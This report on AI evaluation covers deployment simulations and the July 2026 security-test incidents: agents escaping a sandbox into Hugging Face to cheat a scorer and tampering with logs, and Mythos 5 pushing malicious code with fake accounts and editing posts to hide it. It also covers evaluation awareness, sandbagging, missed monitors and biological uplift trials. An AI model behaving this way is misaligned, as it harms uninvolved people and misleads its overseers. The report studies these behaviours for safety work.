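A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people's conversations have changed since the sample was taken. To separate these two causes, the researchers ran a second simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own real conversations.

If the simulation were a perfect copy of the product, the second run would reproduce the actual rates, apart from chance. Any gap beyond chance must come from the simulated environment. The original forecast and the second run use the same model and environment but different conversations, so a gap between them measures the effect of the change in conversations.

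Suppose a fault's actual rate is 40 per 100,000, the second run gives 10 and the original forecast was 15. The environment lowered the estimate by a factor of four, while the older conversations raised it by a factor of 1.5. The errors partly cancel, so the forecast is too low by a factor of about 2.7.

For GPT-5.4, the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the software that runs ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed this. An engineering fault is better news than unpredictable users, but the fix has yet to be shown to improve forecasts for later models.

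The conversations were also a problem, because the rate of a typical fault varied more over the weeks of a single model's use than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may be due to OpenAI changing the model's instructions during that time. Still, it suggests that developers should sample their most recent conversations rather than draw on a longer period, as the study did.

OpenAI had already begun publishing such estimates. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, it forecast that about 0.056% of replies would break its rules on harassment if no other safeguard caught them. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the method "still experimental" and warns that some of the estimates have significant biases.

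### Replaying the work of coding agents

A realistic environment is hardest to build for agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks. A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times to read files, run programs or contact other computers, and each result affects what it does next. The researchers cannot let an unreleased model repeat such work on live systems, because it might delete data or leak secrets, which are among the harms they want to forecast.

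Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with the company's coding agent, Codex. The imitator had access to the original record, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only versions of network services. To test realism, they showed a judge model the real and simulated continuations of a task and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulation 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had them all, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

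OpenAI used this method before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 34 serious incidents for Astra and 73 for Sol. An incident counted as serious if a reasonable user would probably not expect the behaviour and would strongly object to it. In one of Astra's incidents, a user asked it to look into duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

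The difference between 34 and 73 is too large to be chance, but the replay was less convincing than in the earlier work. The judge mistook it for the real record 42.6% of the time. Astra's written reasoning also showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records, which came from a mixture of models. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious incidents. This makes the comparison between the models more trustworthy, though a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

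### Audits with public conversations

People outside OpenAI cannot read ChatGPT's logs, but they can replay conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In 2023 and 2024, its creators offered free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations published. For *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new replies in about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the rates of misalignment with those in ChatGPT.

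The forecasts were rougher but still useful. Their correlation with actual rates was 0.65 on a logarithmic scale, and 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. In the related test by Williams and colleagues, which covered three models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. Forecasts from WildChat also correctly picked which of two models would have the lower rate of a given fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When tested on WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 even showed calculator hacking at close to the real rate, although the conversations are at least a year older than the model.

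WildChat works much less well for faults involving tools and longer tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished a job. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times as large for six such faults as for the others, though very small counts can inflate this raw measure. The conversations are old and short, which helps explain the difference. About two thirds contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

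Outsiders also usually lack the model's full written reasoning, which helps a grader tell a lie from a mistake. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for deception and similar faults only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error in judging whether a model had concealed its uncertainty.

Researchers can use public conversations to compare models from different companies, which do not share their logs with one another. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned behaviour in the responses. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehaviour in invented conversations. The WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of these models.

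This agreement is surprising because WildChat consists mostly of everyday requests. Perhaps models that behave well in ordinary use also tend to behave well when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll suggest another possibility, that Petri's overall score largely reflects ordinary faults such as made-up facts. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge produced nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model and could share the bias.

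Sheahan and Carroll could measure how accurate WildChat's forecasts were only because they work at OpenAI and could check them against its private data. An independent auditor who replays the same conversations with another company's model cannot tell how far off the resulting rates are. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models unusually well, because it consists of conversations with earlier ones. Other companies could help by running the same check on their own traffic and publishing the errors.

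### What past conversations leave out

The ChatGPT sample covers only part of what people do with OpenAI's models. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, temporary chats and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They also excluded the API, the service through which other companies build products on a model, so the forecasts provide little information about those products.

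People may also start using a new model in ways that old records don't contain. In its account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Conversations from before that shift would have underrepresented the users whom flattery could hurt most. All the forecasts in the study were for fairly similar models released a few months apart, and the researchers warn against assuming that such forecasts would remain accurate for a much more capable model.

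Each replay also ends after one reply. If a new model gradually draws someone into a delusion over many messages, the replay will show only one step of that process, and the earlier replies in the conversation will be the old model's. The researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but these experiments were preliminary.

Deployment simulation largely cannot measure rare or deliberate misuse. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure faults that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, but a fault just below that rate would still occur almost 5,000 times in a billion messages. By the 3/n rule, even a million replays without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of three in a million. The replay also stops when the model refuses a request, whereas a determined attacker would rephrase it and try again. OpenAI therefore presents deployment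 simulation as an addition to red-teaming and other targeted tests.

The same grader produces both the forecast and the rate it is checked against, so the two can agree even when both are wrong. With GPT-5.5, for example, OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from conversations had led the grader to flag fabricated facts where there were none. To detect deception, the grader also relies on models writing down their reasoning openly, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

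The method is least useful for open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. The developer does not normally receive a record of users' conversations with the model, and may not know who has fine-tuned it or for what purpose. Before release, the developer could get a rough forecast by replaying conversations from WildChat or from a chatbot of its own, but it could not later check the forecast against what most users experienced.

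## Two security tests in which AI agents attacked real targets

In July 2026, AI agents in two security tests attacked people and organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. People who test models for hacking ability want to see the most an agent can do, so they usually switch off the filters that block cyberattacks, and some have also let agents use the internet. They have often been less cautious than OpenAI is when it replays the work of coding agents. In those replays, another model imitates the agents' tools, so nothing an unreleased model does can hurt anyone.

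### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an environment cut off from other computers. Agents got around the controls meant to block internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They reached some internal datasets and credentials, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

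Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done between 7 and 13 July. About 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Greenblatt (2026), one of the three researchers. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by noze, reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

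METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked, whereas The Decoder had summarised OpenAI's early account as agents breaking in to steal the benchmark's solutions. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole benchmark, and they then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the cheats, including by tampering with logs. SWE-bench's weak tests gave models credit for unfinished work by accident, but these agents deliberately searched for weaknesses in the grading, which led them into another company's systems.

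METR's reconstruction is limited because its investigators had little time and OpenAI could redact their report. The investigators write in their opening statement, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that no unmarked redaction removed anything important to their conclusions. They also judged 7% of the transcripts they examined to be spoofed, so part of the record they worked from was unreliable.

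### Mythos 5 and the software project

The second test took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had allowed internet access, partly so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters.

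In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are rough because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

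In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. When someone questioned the code, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But AISI wrote that several attempts failed only because people were alert, and that no technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent.

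The setup contributed to this behaviour. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the intended task. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. However, agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs with correct instructions, so the faulty prompt is at most part of the explanation.

### A test with real access is a deployment

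It made no difference to the maintainer that the agent was taking a test. Like an agent in ordinary use, it had tools, an internet connection and a goal. The test was in some ways riskier than ordinary use, because AISI had removed the filters and was not monitoring the agents' actions in real time. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier, weaker models and admits that it did not reconsider soon enough as models improved.

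A test like this therefore needs its own risk assessment before it starts, covering what the agent can reach, whom it could harm and who can stop it. The maintainer had not agreed to take part, and even the British medical trial, which asked people to imagine a headache, needed ethical approval first.

AISI has since decided that testers must justify internet access each time. It is also introducing checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, and monitoring that can block an action during a test. It now recommends that evaluators assume a capable model may go beyond its task, and that they limit in advance what it could do.

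Telling an agent that it is offline, or assuming that it is, does not ensure that it is. Anthropic examined four other incidents in which Claude models gained access to real systems during security tests. The prompts said there was no internet access, but the outside company that built the tests had left the connection open by mistake. Meta had a similar incident with its Muse Spark 1.1 model. Kumari reports that Meta now requires independent confirmation that a test environment is isolated and no longer allows real companies in test scenarios.

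Stricter rules have drawbacks. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations and withheld a newer model from AISI's pre-release testing. Each such pause makes the public rely more on developers' tests of their own models. Sealing off a test environment can also make it less realistic, and a model that detects this may behave differently.

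### Replaying the attack with better information

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas" in the exercise. If it was simply mistaken, telling it the truth should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this for AISI in a simulation with no internet connection.

A long-running agent periodically replaces its history with a summary of its work. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced its descriptions of real people as simulated with neutral wording. They added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. They either let the model continue its task from each version for up to 50 turns or asked it directly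 about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. But the clarifications did not reduce the attacks. Even with all 16, the model continued in all 25 runs. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing, so in some of these runs the model sent no malicious code.

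An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. Even three is worrying when the instruction was so clear, but the difference suggests that the model was much better at following a stated rule than at working out from the facts that it should stop.

Anthropic ran its own replays for *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, published the same day as AISI's findings. From one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari. Anthropic had earlier replayed a different incident, in which Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package. In that replay, moderately clearer evidence made little difference, but unambiguous evidence made the model stop. AISI's 16 clarifications may have left more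 room for doubt, or the two situations may have differed in some other way.

### What a model answers and what it does

A tester who had only questioned Mythos 5 would have concluded that it knew the attack was wrong and would not carry it out. Six of the seven models in AISI's main comparison frequently continued the attack in situations where they answered that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. But the result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether a real person would be harmed, there was a clear gap between answers and actions in only three models.

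One possible reason is that a model can judge harm well when asked directly but may not consider it during a difficult task. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that continued the attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm.

But Mythos 5's reasoning was also biased. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. The most common in Mythos 5's answers was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, which is equally consistent with a human programmer using one. All the bad arguments they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish a task, but they had no access to the training data that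 could confirm this.

Anthropic found a similar bias in the incident with the software package. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the original run, without the history that led to them. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the results came from a real system. In July, Anthropic had attributed its incidents mostly to operational mistakes, because the models had described the internet as a simulation in their reasoning. It later said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about a model's beliefs from the model's own statements.

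The same statements can mislead automated monitors. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught such behaviour.

### How newer models differed

AISI built a further test of 100 simulated security challenges to find out how common the behaviour was. Each began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers recorded whether the model then attacked someone outside the exercise. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason for stopping that appeared in its reasoning.

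| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful | under 10% |
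| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | under 10% |

Opus 5.5's zero is more reassuring than GPT-5.5's. Opus 5.5 never developed an attack, whereas GPT-5.5 sometimes did and mostly gave up because something blocked it, so it might have gone further on an easier target. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because about three quarters of its runs hit the length limit before finishing.

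The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better in this test, but their rates of harmful behaviour depend heavily on the scenario. In Anthropic's simulated version of the software-package incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. A company that had run only AISI's 100 scenarios might have concluded that the problem was almost solved. Both organisations used simulations, and AISI used Opus 5, itself one of the models in the table, to run the scenarios and classify the results.

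### Evaluation awareness

A model solving a security challenge already knows that it is in some kind of test, but two other beliefs, whether right or wrong, can distort the results. If it believes that its targets are fake, it may attack them because it sees no harm in it, and the test will overstate the danger. The test will understate the danger if the model suspects that the testers are really studying its conduct and behaves better than usual, as it may.

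Researchers usually measure this awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion, or by asking the model afterwards what the test was for. The two methods can give very different results. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended, in only 2% of AISI's runs. When the researchers asked about the purpose, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The 2% figure leaves out any suspicion the model did not write down, while the 45% figure may be too high because the question prompts the model to look for a hidden purpose.

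Awareness of being tested is now common among leading models, though it varies widely. In a majority of their runs, most of the eight models considered whether the internet services they used were simulated. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate is hard to interpret. It may have attacked only because it was sure that nobody would be hurt. Even so, the attacks were outside its assigned task, and Järviniemi and colleagues count them as misbehaviour.

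For a good result, awareness of being tested is the greater problem. If a model makes no attacks in 300 runs, its true attack rate is probably no more than about 1%, by the 3/n rule. But if it recognised that it was being tested in nine runs out of ten, and always behaves well when it does, only the other 30 runs show how it acts when it doesn't, and the limit on its attack rate in those conditions is about 10%. If it recognised the test every time, the clean result would be no evidence of how it acts when it doesn't suspect one.

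AISI could not say how much safer the newer Claude models are, because those models suspected they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, and models with this suspicion generally did not attack. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between AISI and Anthropic over whether training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Anthropic has some experimental evidence for training, because adding more exercises in good conduct to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on questions kept out of that training. However, those questions were also a test, so the experiment cannot rule out that awareness played a part, and both explanations could be true.

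A rate of suspicion means little without a baseline, because models sometimes suspect they are being tested during real work too. Developers can get a baseline by applying the same measure to ordinary traffic. OpenAI did this with its internal coding records and found a rate of 0.76%. Astra's rate in AISI's test was 89%. The two figures come from different tasks and somewhat different measures, but the gap is so large that the test environment must have seemed artificial. An outside tester without access to a developer's traffic cannot make this comparison directly.

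The 0.76% also matters because a model that occasionally mistakes real work for a simulation could do real damage if it behaves worse in simulations, as Mythos 5 did when it attacked the maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the environment as fake.

### Underperformance, cheating and a failed measurement

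A model's awareness that it is being tested can also distort capability tests. The model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, perhaps because it expects a high score to lead to restrictions or retraining. Testers may find this hard to detect, since deliberate failure can look just like a real lack of ability. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting deliberate failure in an auditing game, in which one team tries to uncover what another has hidden in a model.

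A related worry is that a model might sabotage research meant to make AI safer. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four models and confirmed no cases of sabotage. This is mildly reassuring about those models, though it doesn't rule out sabotage in situations the tests didn't cover.

Cheating is better documented, and it raises scores. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A tester who sees only a final score cannot tell whether the model solved the task, found a way around it or held back, so someone has to examine what the model did. Even that may not reveal which happened, because transcripts can be spoofed, as they were in the Hugging Face case.

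Testers sometimes cannot get a usable score. METR measures a model's ability to work autonomously by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. In June 2026 METR tried and failed to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that is no reason to assume the model's ability is small. The following month, AISI gave the model open internet access in 35 runs of its security challenge, when METR had no reliable figure for how much it could do on its own.

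### Whether the incidents show that testing works

AISI called the July attack "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", and that view has some merit. The incident led to the replays and the 100 new scenarios, and Anthropic has added pre-release tests for the same behaviour. Anthropic's usual safeguards would probably have made such an attack less likely in a public product, so without permissive testing the problem might have stayed hidden for longer.

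But the tests meant to find such behaviour had missed it. A restricted group of customers was already using Mythos 5 when AISI ran its challenge. Before the release, Anthropic had judged the model's conduct roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and better than most earlier Claude models', while noting that it sometimes acted recklessly. In AISI's later scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 8%. Anthropic acknowledges that its audit "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

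AISI's challenge measured hacking ability and was not designed to find this behaviour either. AISI learned of the attack only because its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Anthropic did not know about three of its own incidents, in which agents had attacked real systems, until it searched about 141,000 old transcripts. That search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which came to light in August.

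Testers also did not need real access to reveal the problem. AISI reproduced the behaviour often and in many variations in simulations that could not harm anyone. However, it already knew what to look for, which helped considerably, and newer models are more likely to recognise such simulations. This is a reason to make simulations more realistic, and to allow real access only where a simulation cannot answer the question and the testers can stop the agent before it reaches anyone outside.

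## Biological misuse: benchmark scores, laboratory trials and recorded cases

Testers can build a simulated computer network to see how an agent attacks it. Biological weapons have no acceptable equivalent, because a complete test of whether a model helps someone make and use one would require someone to do it. Researchers therefore measure parts of the process and try to infer the rest.

Evaluators most want to know a model's uplift, which is how much better people with the model perform a task than people without it. Much of biology is already in textbooks, papers and videos, so a model can give a correct answer that adds nothing to what a search would have found. Uplift can be zero, or negative if the model misleads people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label because the word implies an improvement that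 the evidence does not always support.

### The steps between knowledge and harm

No existing test covers everything a person would need to cause harm: answers to technical questions, a workable plan, laboratory skill, materials and equipment, and a way to use the result.

| Step | Tests that reach it |
|---|---|
| Answering questions | Benchmarks |
| Planning | Trials and agent tests in which the product is a written plan, a design or computer code |
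| Bench work | Laboratory trials with stand-in tasks |
| Acquiring materials and equipment | Some planning exercises, and only on paper |
| Use | None |

If every step is necessary, the chance of completing all of them is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone has a 20% chance of producing a sound plan, a 5% chance of carrying it out at the bench and a 10% chance of getting what they need. Their overall chance of success is 0.1%. A model that raises the chance of a sound plan to 60% triples the overall chance, but only to 0.3%. A large uplift at one step can therefore leave the overall chance small, and testing that step alone cannot show whether it does.

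Ho and Berg, researchers at Epoch AI, reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025). They found that the tests mostly did not cover the two obstacles that sceptics stress: physical skill learned by doing, and access to a well-equipped laboratory. They note that laboratory access is expensive and hard to arrange without being noticed, but that quite a lot of people already have it, so this obstacle would not stop everyone.

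### The Virology Capabilities Test

Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test (2025) among the most informative published benchmarks about real risk. The test, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, many with images. The questions cover methods with dual-use potential but leave out overtly hazardous material, so even a perfect score would be only indirect evidence that a model could help someone make a weapon.

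Each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes all the true ones and no others. Guessing would succeed one time in 16 with four statements and about one time in 1,000 with ten. Expert virologists who could use the internet averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4%, according to *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's own evaluations. Different organisations ran the two tests, so the five-point gap may not mean much.

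Refusals can make a dangerous model appear to lack knowledge. On a related SecureBio test about human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions but did very well on the few it answered. GPT-5.5 refused none of the virology questions, and OpenAI had switched off its biological filters for the test. But on some longer computer tasks, GPT-5.5 output a refusal and then part of the solution, so counting refusals would have overstated its safety.

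Ho and Berg argue that low scores on such benchmarks are more informative than high ones. A model that cannot answer the questions probably adds little risk, but one that can may or may not help an amateur, who has to know what to ask and then do the work.

### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI and SecureBio, gave 57 novices problems from eight biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Some novices had only the internet, while others could also use several leading models of mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. The time limit ranged from 1.5 hours for a single question to 13 hours for the longest task.

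With models, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, between a three- and fourfold increase. The figure in the paper's abstract, 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 5% success rate corresponds to odds of about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.22, or a success rate of about 18%. From the same 5% baseline, the confidence interval corresponds to success rates of roughly 12% to 27%.

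On the virology test, the novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Their score with models was higher than the experts' score, but the best models usually did better still on their own. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the best model scored 60.5% and the novices with models scored 42.2%. In the British medical trial, people using models also did worse than the models did alone.

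Only 47 of the participants were randomly assigned. They had technical backgrounds and could program, and they did the coding and multi-step tasks. The virology scores come from a separate group of ten people with academic backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, who alternated between working with and without models. This lets researchers compare each person's results with and without models, but ten people are a small sample for a claim about novices in general.

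On the longest task, the novices scored no better with models (53.4%) than without them (58.2%). Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. They had also left a required part out of the instructions, so the result is hard to interpret.

### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest laboratory trial of this kind. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues report it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

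Participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025, on five tasks that model parts of producing a virus. They received safety training and a general four-hour course on using language models, but no technical instruction. They had to work out the methods themselves and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters off. Staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

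The main outcome, fixed in advance, was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks. Very few did.

| | Computer study | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Assignment | 47 at random, 10 alternating | All at random |
| Time allowed | 1.5 to 13 hours per problem or task | 39 sessions of four hours |
| Main result without models | About 5% accuracy | 6.6% completed the sequence |
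| Main result with models | Just over 17% accuracy | 5.2% completed the sequence |
| Effect (95% confidence interval) | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Participants with models had higher success rates on four of the five separate tasks, though no difference was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). Participants with models also completed this task about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap in success was significant, but this comparison is weaker because attendance was determined after random assignment.

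Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group than of the control group completed each step in 21 cases. The models apparently helped people start and make progress more than they helped them finish. That progress could matter in practice, because someone with more than eight weeks might eventually finish.

### What a ratio of 0.79 leaves open

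In the laboratory trial, 4 of 77 people with AI models and 5 of 76 without them completed the core sequence. The uplift, as a ratio of success rates, is (4/77) ÷ (5/76) = 0.79, which at face value means the models made success about a fifth less likely.

The usual way to get an interval is to work with the logarithm of the ratio, here −0.24. Its standard error is √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76), or about 0.65. Nearly all of this comes from the terms 1/4 and 1/5, so the number of successes limits the precision, not the number of participants. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives −1.51 and 1.04, which convert back to ratios of 0.22 and 2.83. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small counts and got 0.24 to 2.62.

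If 66 of every 1,000 novices would complete the sequence without a model, the interval is compatible with between 16 and 173 completing it with a model. Two more successes in the model group would have moved the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. A developer could truthfully report that this trial found "no significant uplift", but not that uplift was absent or even small.

The researchers planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, while a survey of subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Both overestimated how often the novices would succeed. At the actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and it would have missed a threefold increase about a quarter of the time.

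Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. This is the best single estimate from the trial, and it suggests a modest benefit. But the researchers designed the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a preregistered result.

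Some kinds of study can use larger samples. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study that compared a pre-release model against internet access, using 527 teams of non-experts spread over chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Months of supervised bench work for that many people would be far more expensive.

### Why the two trials differ

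The obvious explanation is that carrying out a procedure is harder than reading about it. A novice can get full credit on a benchmark by copying the model's answer, but in a laboratory they also have to recognise healthy cells, keep samples clean and notice when something has gone wrong. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because it is easier to learn a movement by watching it than by reading a description.

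However, growing cells turned out to be the easier part, although the researchers had expected it to be hard because it depends on manual skill. More than half of the people without models managed it. Nearly everyone failed the later tasks, and lack of manual skill was only part of the reason. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations, which showed that the models frequently gave wrong advice, including about which materials and methods to choose.

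The novices may also have failed to get the best answers from the models. In the laboratory, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify a problem. Yet people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, did not do significantly better at growing cells. Poor use of the models also cannot explain the whole difference between the trials, because the novices in the computer study did worse than the models alone and still gained a great deal.

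The age of the models cannot explain the difference either, since both trials used largely the same generation. Chance may account for some of it. Converted to an odds ratio, the main laboratory result has an interval of roughly 0.2 to 3.0, which slightly overlaps the computer study's 2.63 to 6.87. But the two ratios measure success at different tasks, so there is no reason to expect them to agree even with perfect data.

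### Five cases among Claude's users

Both trials studied recruited participants. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which Anthropic published on 10 September 2026, describes what some real users did. Alongside many cases of fraud, hacking and surveillance, it includes five in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries.

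One case began when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application presented the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days and began sending biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

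In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments. Because of the filters on Anthropic's stronger models, the researcher could use only two weak ones for this work. The company estimated that they provided limited uplift, mainly clerical help with analysis and study design. A customer of a different reseller used the much stronger Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour.

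The filter largely allowed the last two projects, as Anthropic had intended, because it is mainly meant to keep novices away from known weapons. These users were scientists studying new compounds that might become either medicines or poisons. No filter can determine which from the text of a question alone, so Anthropic now argues that only users whose identity and purpose it has checked should get the most advanced biological abilities.

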